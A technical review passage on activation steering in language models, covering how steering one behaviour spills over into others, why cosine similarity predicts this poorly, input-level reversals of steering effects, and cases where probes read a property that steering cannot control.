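The cosine similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors poorly predicts how much steering one behaviour will change the other. In Ong and colleagues' data, it explained 6% of the variation in side effects in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen2.5 7B. The best of several variants explained 23%. Vectors with a higher cosine to the refusal vector didn't increase refusal more, so a low cosine with a safety-related direction is no evidence that a vector is safe.

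Steering towards one behaviour can increase a second, while steering towards the second reduces the first. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't correctly predict both effects in these pairs.

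Steering towards one behaviour can raise a second even if steering towards the second lowers the first, because the vector that changes a behaviour needn't be the direction in which later layers read it. Suppose that the steering vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and that later layers read the two behaviours along $(1, -0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. Steering towards thoroughness also raises uncertainty by 0.5, while steering towards uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.5. These side effects occur even though the steering vectors are perpendicular, with a cosine of zero. Ong and colleagues report that Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim likewise found that making steering vectors perpendicular didn't stop them from interfering with one another.

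### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues' forecasts treat the two roles separately. They need only ordinary, unsteered replies, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model. From these, the researchers train a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, at a layer four or five layers after the one they steer. They also fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later layer's activation from the earlier one's. The forecast for the effect of steering vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

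$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i) .$$

$W v_i$ estimates what the steering vector $v_i$ becomes after passing through the layers, and the probe then scores the result. Swapping the two behaviours gives a different formula, so the two predictions can have opposite signs.

To test the forecasts, the researchers left out one steered behaviour at a time and compared the predicted order of its side effects with the measured order. The table shows the average rank correlation. It covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably, and the last row estimates the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise.

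| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Limit set by noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecasts beat the cosine but remain far from the limit. For the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, they got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. The plain cosine did almost as well on this test, at 66% to 75%, and the difference could be chance.

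The size of an effect was harder to forecast. Some behaviours change easily no matter which behaviour is steered. Using a list of these to pick out the largest side effects worked more often than using the forecasts, but making the list requires measurements from other steering vectors.

Most of the error came from the probes. Replacing $W v_i$ with the actual change in activations after steering gave correlations of only 0.33 to 0.45. Replacing the probes with directions fitted to the measured effects of other steering vectors raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70. The change in activations therefore contained much more information about the side effects than the probes could extract. A direction that detects a behaviour in ordinary text predicts only moderately well how steering will change that behaviour.

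### Side effects on safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) studied how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to change refusal, hallucination or social bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Three of their five methods use a mean-difference direction, though two of those remove it from the activations instead of adding it.

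Social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgements changed the most. The average change was over 10 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 points, so someone who checked only those tests would have missed the main side effects. The losses in reasoning may be small partly because Siu and colleagues limited the steering strength. They rejected any setting with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions, and lifting this limit often more than doubled the side effects.

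Steering toward the same goal could also have opposite side effects in different models. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition explains this, since each model may arrange its features differently, but they haven't tested this hypothesis. Confounded training texts could also contribute.

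Conditional steering adds or removes the direction only when a prompt's activations resemble a reference vector. In tests, this often reduced the side effects with little loss of the intended change, but didn't eliminate them. It can avoid steering prompts that don't need it, but it applies the same direction to those that do, so other behaviours can still change along with the intended one.

### Why the ordinary angle can mislead

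So far, "overlap" has meant the ordinary angle between two vectors. Park and colleagues show that training doesn't determine this angle. In symbols, a language model's last step gives the next token $y$ the probability

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big) ,$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation for text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Suppose we divide the second number of every final activation by 3 and multiply the second number of every unembedding vector by 3. All the dot products stay the same, and so do all the predictions. But two steering vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which were at right angles, become $(1, \tfrac{1}{3})$ and $(1, -\tfrac{1}{3})$, with a cosine of 0.8. Training judges a model only by its predictions, so it has no reason to prefer one version to the other.

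Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure of angle based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which separable concepts are always at right angles. To estimate one, they assume that knowing one concept's value for a random word in the vocabulary says little about a separable concept's value. This leads to

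$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma' ,$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary.

The same matrix turns a direction for reading a concept into one for steering it. If $\bar\gamma$ is the average difference between the unembedding vectors of pairs like "queen" and "king", the steering vector is $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$. In theory, this vector has a positive dot product with its own concept's reading direction and a zero dot product with the reading directions of all separable concepts. The push along $(0.8, -0.6)$ in the caution example met the same two conditions. The formula resembles the discriminant formula, but it uses the covariance of word vectors instead of the covariance of activations within a class.

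In Llama 2 7B, steering from male to female made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change the odds of "King" against "king", as the theory predicts. The directions for most of the 27 concepts tested were also nearly perpendicular to each other under the new measure. This second result is weak evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies the same transformation to made-up categories of unrelated words and to an untrained unembedding matrix, and finds nearly perpendicular directions in both cases. It finds the same for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions.

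The method is also hard to apply to most steering, because it covers only the final activations and concepts that pairs of single words can express. Researchers usually steer middle layers towards concepts such as honesty. Ong and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of measure matters for that kind of steering too. Whitening based on the covariance of activations raised the share of side effects that the cosine explained from 6% to 21% in Gemma 3 4B and from 1% to 23% in Gemma 3 12B, but lowered it slightly in Qwen2.5 7B.

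### Choosing the least disruptive activation

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes COAST, a method that tries to limit spill-over directly. It looks for the new activation that reaches a chosen alignment with the steering direction while disturbing other features least, instead of adding a fixed vector.

Let $h$ be the original activation and $d$ the steering direction, both scaled to length 1. For any other feature direction $f$, moving the activation to $x$ changes the feature's reading by $f \cdot (x - h)$. Squaring this change and averaging it over all features gives the problem

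$$\min_x\; (x - h)^\top \Sigma\, (x - h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x \rVert = 1, \quad d \cdot x = c .$$

The first condition keeps the activation's length fixed, and the second sets its cosine with the steering direction to $c$. $\Sigma$ is the average of $f f^\top$ over the other features. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues use the average of $h h^\top$ over 100,000 tokens of web text instead. This penalizes movement more along directions in which ordinary activations have larger components.

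If changes in all directions carry the same penalty, the best solution is a plain rotation towards $d$. Otherwise, a different solution can be better. Take $d = (1, 0, 0)$, $h = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = 0.6$, and suppose that changes to the second number are penalised ten times as heavily as changes to the third. Rotation gives $(0.6, 0.64, 0.48)$. The best solution is about $(0.6, 0.73, 0.32)$, which changes the second number less and the third more, and reduces their combined penalty by more than half. In practice, COAST starts from the rotation and takes a single step towards the best solution, which makes generation 0.9% to 4% slower than without steering.

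Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on one safety-related behaviour in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same rate of steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with vector addition, and it stayed close to that of the unsteered models. But plain rotation did almost equally well:

| Model | Average accuracy, rotation (%) | Average accuracy, COAST (%) |
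|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4 | 71.4 |

COAST and rotation differed in steering success by at most about two percentage points, so nearly all of their advantage over vector addition must come from something they share, not from the weighting by $\Sigma$. One candidate is fixed length, although Aparin and Gaintseva's results make this doubtful. Another is that both methods scaled $c$ by how strongly each token already aligned with the steering direction, so tokens unrelated to the behaviour hardly moved, whereas vector addition pushed every token equally. This scaling also meant that both methods could weaken or reverse a token's alignment but not strengthen it. The test therefore provides little evidence about adding a concept that the text doesn't already contain.

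The weighting might also be wrong. $\Sigma$ describes which directions activations use, and *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* found no special overlap between these and the sharp directions that disturb predictions most. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their measure of damage and benchmark accuracy in Qwen2.5 14B, but they obtained it by varying the steering strength. Any measure that grows with strength would correlate with falling accuracy in the same way.

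## Why the same vector helps on some inputs and backfires on others

A benchmark score is an average over many inputs, so it can rise even when steering makes the model worse on a large minority of them. A constant vector shifts every activation by the same amount, but the activations start in different places, and how later layers respond to the shift depends on the starting point.

This example uses six made-up questions with two possible answers each. The logit difference is the model's pre-softmax score for the intended answer minus its score for the other. If it is positive, the model picks the intended answer.

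| Question | Logit difference before steering | After steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Average | −0.25 | 0.75 | +1.0 |

Steering raises the average by 1, and the model picks the intended answer on four questions instead of three. But it now gets questions 5 and 6 wrong, which it got right before steering. Researchers call such inputs anti-steerable, because the vector moves the behaviour opposite to the intended direction. An input is anti-steerable if steering lowers its logit difference at all, even if the model's answer stays the same.

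None of this could happen if the later layers simply took the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction $u$. The effect of steering would then be

$$u \cdot (h + \alpha v) - u \cdot h = \alpha\, u \cdot v ,$$

which doesn't contain $h$ and is therefore the same for every input. In a real model, the direction that matters depends on the input $x$. For a small shift, the logit difference changes by about $\alpha\, g(x) \cdot v$, where $g(x)$ lists how strongly it responds to each number in the activation. The input is anti-steerable if $g(x)$ and $v$ are more than 90 degrees apart. Cleaning the sharp directions out of $v$ may prevent some reversals, but it can't make $g(x)$ the same for all inputs.

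### Reversals in multiple-choice questions

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this variation input by input. They used 40 datasets, most of which consist of questions that a language model wrote to test other models for traits such as narcissism or a wish for power. They computed a CAA vector for each dataset and added it to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A question's "steerability" is the slope of its logit difference against the strength, and a question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

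On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Most slopes lay around one positive value on the dataset for willingness to accept a harmless change of goals, but they formed two clusters on the dataset for preferring immediate rewards. In some datasets with two clusters, one cluster was negative.

The answer format partly explains this. Suppose a vector's effect on the behaviour itself raises the logit difference between the intended answer and the alternative by $c$, and the vector also raises the logit of "A" relative to "B" by $a$. The total effect is $c + a$ when the intended answer is A and $c - a$ when it is B. With $c = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, the A questions gain 1.5 and the B questions lose 0.5. The average effect is a gain of 0.5, although half of the questions are anti-steerable.

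Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they had balanced the training data, so that the intended answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". Vectors generally worked better when the intended answer was "Yes". The favoured letter depended on the behaviour being steered. It was B for accepting a change of goals and A for awareness of being a language model. Balancing removes the average difference between the letters from the vector, but it doesn't make later layers respond equally to what remains. Correcting a model's usual preference for one letter wouldn't help either, because the bias is in how much the answer changes under steering. The letter and the word together explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but little on others.

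A badly chosen layer doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers repeated the layer search on the datasets that steered worst, nearly all had the same best layer as before. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

Changing the prompt usually weakened the effect of steering. The researchers inserted sentences such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to encourage or discourage a behaviour, then applied vectors computed from prompts without them. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets under the new prompts as under the original, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the average effect was smaller, especially in Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer worse when the new prompt had changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. These correlations were weak (−0.26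 and −0.46), but they suggest a problem for steering, since people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

### When the training pairs disagree

Braun looked for the cause in the activations used to compute the vector. He steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 on 36 datasets of the same type. About a third of all test questions were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

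Braun measured how well training pairs agree by taking the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the average difference, which is the CAA vector. He also measured how well the two classes separate along that vector, using the same $d'$ that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers. Datasets with better agreement or separation tended to have larger average steering effects and a smaller share of anti-steerable questions, and these rank correlations were statistically significant for both measures.

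Individual differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel, which makes their average shorter. In the most steerable datasets, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average vector. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long. If all the individual differences have length $L$ and their average has length $s$, the mean cosine between them and the average is exactly $s/L$. That gives about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable, or typical angles of about 60 degrees and more than 75 degrees.

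This also makes the link between agreement and effect size harder to interpret. Braun used a strength of 1 without equalising the vectors' lengths, so datasets with good agreement were steered with longer vectors, which alone would produce larger effects. The link between agreement and reversals is better evidence, because lengthening a small steering vector doesn't reverse its effect.

Poor agreement between pairs may come partly from the answer letters. The difference includes "A minus B" in half of the pairs and "B minus A" in the other half. These letter parts cancel out in the average but make the individual differences disagree. If the letters were the only source of disagreement, and individual differences were four times as long as their average, the letter part would be almost four times as long as the behaviour part. Braun also treats the letter bias as one case of a more general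 disagreement between pairs.

Changing the training prompts did not fix this. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, compared seven types of prompt. The types varied in whether they contained the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type was clearly better, and 29% to 43% of test questions were anti-steerable, depending on the type. More data wouldn't have helped much, because about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets.

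Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single direction in the model, but one of his results complicates this. The datasets that were easy to steer were largely the same across prompt types, but the questions that were easy to steer varied much more. For some pairs of prompt types, questions that responded well to one vector tended to respond badly to the other. Whether a question is anti-steerable therefore depends partly on the vector, and another vector for the same behaviour may steer it in the intended direction.

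Agreement and separation are measured once per dataset, so they can't identify which inputs will backfire. They are also correlated and may have the same cause. The experiments used one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well the predictions hold for other models, layers and tasks.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, instead predicts steerability by applying the model's output (unembedding) matrix to each layer's activations and checking how often the highest-scoring token is the right answer. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, tested in five models, the best layer's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. A concept about continents reached an accuracy of 0.70, and steering raised the target answer's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts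 about odd and even numbers, accuracy stayed below 0.05 and steering typically had almost no effect. But when Billa compared tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. This method, too, ranks whole concepts, so it doesn't explain why steering effects vary between inputs.

### Fifty behaviours in open-ended replies

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no sign that separation predicts steering success. They steered Llama 3.1 8B along mean differences for 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies from 0 to 100. The correlation between a behaviour's separation and its average grade was −0.045.

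This conflicts with Braun's result less than it seems. Bas and Novak measured the size of the gap between positive and negative examples, whereas Braun's $d'$ divides that gap by the spread within each class. A large gap with an even larger spread therefore counts as good separation by their measure but poor separation by $d'$. They also graded the behaviour after steering, not the change that steering caused, so a behaviour that the model shows anyway could score well even with a useless vector.

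The type of behaviour mattered more:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak think that steering can strengthen dispositions the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That is plausible, but the categories ranked differently when the researchers varied the steering strength, with characters and formatting styles reaching higher peak grades than personality traits. The steered replies were also poor overall. Their relevance averaged 44, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence averaged 49, compared with 88. Some of the low grades for public figures may therefore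 be due to irrelevant or incoherent text rather than missing knowledge.

### Does the vector encode correctness or the model's own preference?

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a reason a vector might help on one question and backfire on another. A model can express the same answer in many ways. They call the set of texts that give answer $a$ its "answer basin", and the total probability of those texts its mass, $m(a)$. On their account, a vector computed from correct and wrong answers largely captures which answers are probable under the model.

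For steering, they make a testable prediction. Let $m'(a)$ be the mass of answer $a$ after steering, and let the vector point from less probable answers towards more probable ones. Then

$$m(a) > m(b) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln\frac{m'(a)}{m(a)} > \ln\frac{m'(b)}{m(b)} .$$

Whichever answer was ahead moves further ahead. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of the leading answer by 1.65. A correct answer that starts at 70% rises to 79%, but one that starts at 30% falls to 21%.

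They tested this on Gemma 3 4B with BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, and SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. They computed a separate steering vector for each dataset by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. For this they used 100 BBQ and 300 SafetyBench questions on which the model already favoured the correct answer. They then applied each vector to the same number of new questions on which the model favoured the correct answer, and to the same number on which it favoured the wrong one.

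On both datasets, the vector favoured whichever answer was already more probable, whether or not it was correct. A vector that encoded correctness should have favoured the correct answer both in the group where it was already more probable and in the group where the wrong answer was. Averaging the two groups would have hidden these opposite effects.

However, this test is somewhat one-sided because the correct answer was also the more probable one on every training question, so the vector could reflect either property. Let $c$ be the part of the activation difference due to correctness and $p$ the part due to probability. Questions where the correct answer is more probable give the vector $c + p$, and questions where the wrong answer is more probable give $c - p$. These two vectors are nearly the same if $c$ is much larger than $p$, and nearly opposite if $p$ is much larger than $c$.

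Yu and colleagues computed both vectors from 80 questions each, for two models and three datasets. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection, although both were computed as "correct minus wrong". This supports the probability account, but a projection can exaggerate the opposition. For example, the vectors $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$ have a cosine of 0.8, but look exactly opposite if only the first coordinate is plotted. Measuring the cosine in the full activation space would give better evidence, as would steering with the average of the two vectors, which cancels $p$ and leaves $c$.

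Their probes gave similar results. In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the more probable one, chose the correct answer to 78% of four-choice science questions. The results on mathematics problems fit the account less well. A probe trained on problems where the correct answer was the least probable chose a correct solution for 71% of new problems, compared with 79% for a probe trained on problems where the correct answer was the most probable. If the first probe had mainly learned to prefer improbable answers, it would probably have done much worse.

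Someone who thinks the vector encodes correctness could reply that it encodes which answer the model represents as correct. Steering would then move a model further towards a wrong answer if the model represents that answer as correct, which is consistent with what Yu and colleagues found. The two views predict different results only when a model gives an answer that it internally represents as false, and multiple-choice probabilities alone can't identify such cases.

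The probability account could explain Li and colleagues' success on TruthfulQA, but it fits poorly with their slight gain in accuracy on TriviaQA. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, so LLaMA-7B may have assigned higher probability to many of the false answers. A vector computed from such questions would point towards less probable answers, which on similar questions are often the true ones. The same vector should then have lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model already assigned higher probability to the correct answer about 90% of the time.

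The account may also help explain Braun's predictors. In Qwen2.5 7B, questions with a larger probability gap between the answers gave activation differences that were longer and more closely aligned with each other. Perhaps the datasets that are easy to steer are those on which the model has clear preferences.

### Adjusting the push to the input

If one constant push doesn't suit every input, an obvious remedy is to vary its strength. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the push by a gate $g(h)$ between 0 and 1. For a constant steering vector, their method becomes

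$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v, \qquad g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}} .$$

Each steered layer has its own gate, a logistic probe with weights $\theta$ and bias $b$. To reduce toxicity, for example, the probe is trained to tell toxic texts from ordinary ones that should not be steered. At a strength of 4, a token with a gate value of 0.95 gets a push of 3.8, and one with 0.05 gets a push of 0.2. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the gate takes about 8,200 operations per token and layer, a tiny fraction of what the layer itself takes.

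The gated version reduced toxicity with less loss of general performance than the same steering methods without a gate. It also did better than three other conditional methods, one of which makes a single yes-or-no decision from the input.

A gate can miss an input that needs steering or steer one that doesn't. When the unwanted behaviour is rare, even a fairly accurate gate makes many errors of the second kind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs need steering, and the gate opens for 90% of these and 10% of the rest. It misses 10 inputs that need steering and steers 90 that don't, so half of the inputs it steers don't need it. This is still far better than a constant vector, which would steer all 900 inputs that don't need it.

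If the classifier can't tell the two kinds of text apart at some layer, its output stays near 0.5, and every token gets about half the steering strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest skipping layers where the classifier's accuracy is too low. They also train the gate on averages over whole texts, because individual tokens aren't labelled, but apply it to one token at a time. Gates can also fail on unfamiliar text. In Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the honesty boundary led to over-steering on neutral tokens. In Sadeghi and Becker's PopQA test, gating clearly helped only in Qwen.

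This kind of gate detects whether an input needs steering, but doesn't predict whether the vector will steer it in the intended direction. To prevent reversals, the gate would have to detect anti-steerable inputs, which requires training data on how inputs responded to the vector. If Yu and colleagues are right about correctness, the gate would have to determine whether the model's preferred answer is right, which is even harder. A gate that could do this could correct the answer without a steering vector.

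Wang and colleagues vary the direction instead of the strength. For each selected attention head, their method IDEEA groups the activations of positive examples into two to six clusters, and does the same for the negative examples. It then pairs each negative cluster with a positive one, and the steering direction for each pair runs from the negative centre to the positive centre. IDEEA compares all possible pairings (at most 720, with six clusters) and keeps the one whose directions are most similar to one another. During generation, it uses either the direction for the cluster nearest to the current activation or the direction that best aligns with that activation.

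On TruthfulQA, IDEEA improved the product of truthfulness and informativeness by an average of 9.9%, and by up to 23.5%, over the best single-direction method. This average gain could mean that fewer answers got worse, or that answers that already responded to steering improved more.

Choosing a direction for each input can work less well than using the average direction for all of them if the choice is often wrong. Suppose that half of the inputs need a push in one direction, half need one at right angles to it, and every push has length 1. The right choice moves an input by 1 in the direction it needs, and the wrong choice moves it by 0. The average direction moves every input by 0.71, so choosing does better overall only if the choice is right more than 71% of the time. When the two directions are only 40 degrees apart, a wrong choice still moves the input by 0.77, but the average direction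 moves it by 0.94. By making its directions similar, IDEEA limits both the harm from a wrong choice and the gain from a right one. Each direction also comes from only some of the examples, which makes it noisier than an average over all of them.

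## When a probe can read a property but a shift cannot control it

A steering vector can raise average performance even if it backfires on some questions. But sometimes a probe detects a property well, and adding the probe's weights or the mean difference still produces no reliable gain, even on average. In most known cases, the property is whether the model's reasoning or answer is correct.

There are at least three possible reasons why a probe can read a property that a shift cannot control. Later layers may not use the information, which is then only a by-product of other processing. The model may use it, but in a different part of the network or at a different point in the text from where the researcher steers. Or the property may be an outcome, such as being correct, that requires something different for each question, which a constant vector can't provide.

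These explanations lead to different predictions. If later layers don't use a direction, erasing it should change nothing. If the model uses the information somewhere else, steering should work when applied at the right layer and token. If the property is an outcome, no choice of layer, token or strength will help much, although steering may still change the output in other ways.

### Steering a small model's arithmetic

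Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, built an arithmetic task called ChainSearch to study this. Each problem gives the model six numbers, some of which it must combine to reach a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target 425. If the model multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450 and doesn't find a way from there to 425, it can write BACK to return to an earlier state, then multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. It ends by writing out the whole expression.

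They trained a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters from scratch, first on random searches and then on about 800,000 worked solutions. It solved 71% of new problems. The model was small enough that they could test many directions in many places.

Each step of a solution has one label for whether the current numbers can still reach the target without going back, and another for whether the final expression will be correct. The researchers trained probes for both on the attention heads, the residual stream, the feed-forward outputs and the final normalised activations. Probes for final correctness did better than chance early in a solution and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. At the attention heads, the probe weights and the mean difference each kept a similar direction from one token to the next, as one would expect if the model represented correctness consistently.

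They then steered with both directions, and with a third vector optimised to make correct final expressions more likely. The table shows how many of 256 new problems each vector fixed and broke when applied to attention heads. The intervals follow from these counts.

| Vector | Fixed | Broke | Net change (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 | +0.4 | −1.9 to +2.7 |
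| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 | −1.6 | −4.0 to +0.9 |
| Optimised for correct answers | 5 | 3 | +0.8 | −1.4 to +2.9 |

At its usual accuracy, the model would get about 74 of these problems wrong without steering, and no vector fixed more than five. A gain of more than about three points is unlikely for any of these settings.

Nwadike and colleagues also varied the number of heads, the kind of activation, the token position, and the vector's strength and sign. Reversing the sign didn't reliably reverse the effect. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors did affect the length of the solutions, how often the model backtracked, and whether it wrote a valid expression, so the later layers were responding to them.

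The optimised vector was not trained to improve the model's search, which is what it had to do in the test. Its training rewarded correct answers directly, which makes its result seem the hardest to explain away, but the researchers added the vector at one point in a solution the model had already written and kept the rest of the solution fixed. If the written search had failed, the training target was a correct expression that didn't follow from it. The choice of strength was also rough, because the researchers compared strengths on only 16 problems, of which the model would normally get about five wrong.

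The AUROC of 0.94 may also make steering look more promising than it is, because it was measured at the end of the solution, when the search is over and little is left to change.

Even so, a badly chosen location probably isn't the explanation, since none of the many locations worked. More likely, a constant vector can't make answers correct. If one problem requires multiplying 10 by 50 and another requires adding 5 and 7, the same vector can't specify which numbers to combine in both. At most, it can change a general habit, such as how readily the model goes back to earlier steps. This can sometimes help, and Nwadike and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that raised accuracy by steering how models reflect or switch between approaches.

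### Information the model doesn't use

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, describe a case that fits the by-product explanation better. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss and fewer once the loss is settled. To see whether Gemma 3 4B makes a similar distinction, they used 756 pairs of prompts to compute the mean difference at layer 18 between settled and open gains or losses. The direction also separated new settled prompts from new open ones.

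They then steered the model on 648 prompts that asked for a risky decision, such as a bet of 1 to 1,000 francs. Pushing towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 francs, and an equally strong push towards "open" raised it by 12. The median change was zero in both cases.

When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether a gain or loss was settled, it was right only 52% of the time, so it barely used the information even when the question was about it. However, steering also had little effect on these answers, raising the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20% in one direction and lowering it to 12% in the other. Steering with a vector that hardly changes how the model describes a situation is a weak test of whether that description affects its bets. Some of the direct questions also contained the instruction twice by mistake.

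A probe can also read information before the model has learned to use it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies their developers had released from eight stages of training. Probes predicted the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every stage, but the models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the last stage. The early probes may have been detecting something that came almost directly from the words of the prompt.

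Steering along the probe weights had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made the correct answer less likely in four early combinations and more likely in one. Xun used a threshold of two standard deviations, which would produce about two false positives in 48 tests, so some of these five effects may be due to chance.

### The wrong place or the wrong moment

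By the end of training, the largest Pythia model could use the information when answering, but steering along the probe weights still had no detectable effect. Perhaps later layers read the information along another direction, or attention heads had already moved it to another token.

The experiment can't settle this, because it was least sensitive in the largest models. The largest effect in any model was a change of 0.016 in the logit difference, while the noise level was 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion one. Xun also argues that the models used the direction less and less during training, because the typical size of the activations along it grew by up to 57 times while the effect of a push stayed below 0.11% of that size. But this percentage divides a change in logits by a length in activation space, so it has no natural maximum of 100% and doesn't measure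 how much of the signal the model used.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, give an example in which the model could be getting the same information from a different source. They took correct step-by-step solutions by Gemma 2 9B, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model ignored the error in 45% of cases, pointed it out and corrected it in 27%, and followed it to a wrong answer in 28%. The best probe distinguished these behaviours with 75% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the most common one.

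Jia and Mu then steered at layer 21 along the weights of a probe for whether the model followed the error. Neither adding nor subtracting this direction reliably changed the model's behaviour at any strength they tried. Steering along eight directions together changed the behaviour in 14 of the 57 cases in which the model had followed the error. This was the best result among dozens of settings, so a repeat would probably find a smaller effect.

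The shift likely fails because the error stays in the text. Attention heads can read it again at every new token, and shifting the activations at one layer doesn't remove it. Jia and Mu didn't test this explanation. One way to test it would be to steer only the tokens that contain the error.

Their probes also partly detected an artifact of the labelling. Accuracy was 99.9% with labels from a simple keyword rule, but fell to 75% when a language model relabelled the examples. The keyword labels partly reflected which type of error the researchers had inserted. A probe can detect the error type easily, but the error type has little to do with whether the model will recover.

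Probes for a model's final answer raise a similar problem. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied puzzles in which Qwen3.5 4B compares several candidate answers in writing. Sixteen tokens before the model named its answer in the conclusion, a probe identified that answer 18% of the time, about chance. One token before, the probe was right 86% of the time.

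They also trained two probes on the token just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. The probe for the candidate the model was about to mention was right 97% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time. So a probe that seems to detect a decision may only detect the next word, and steering along its direction might change that word without changing the decision. In Qwen3 8B, however, with different questions and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate.

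### Why one vector can't make answers correct

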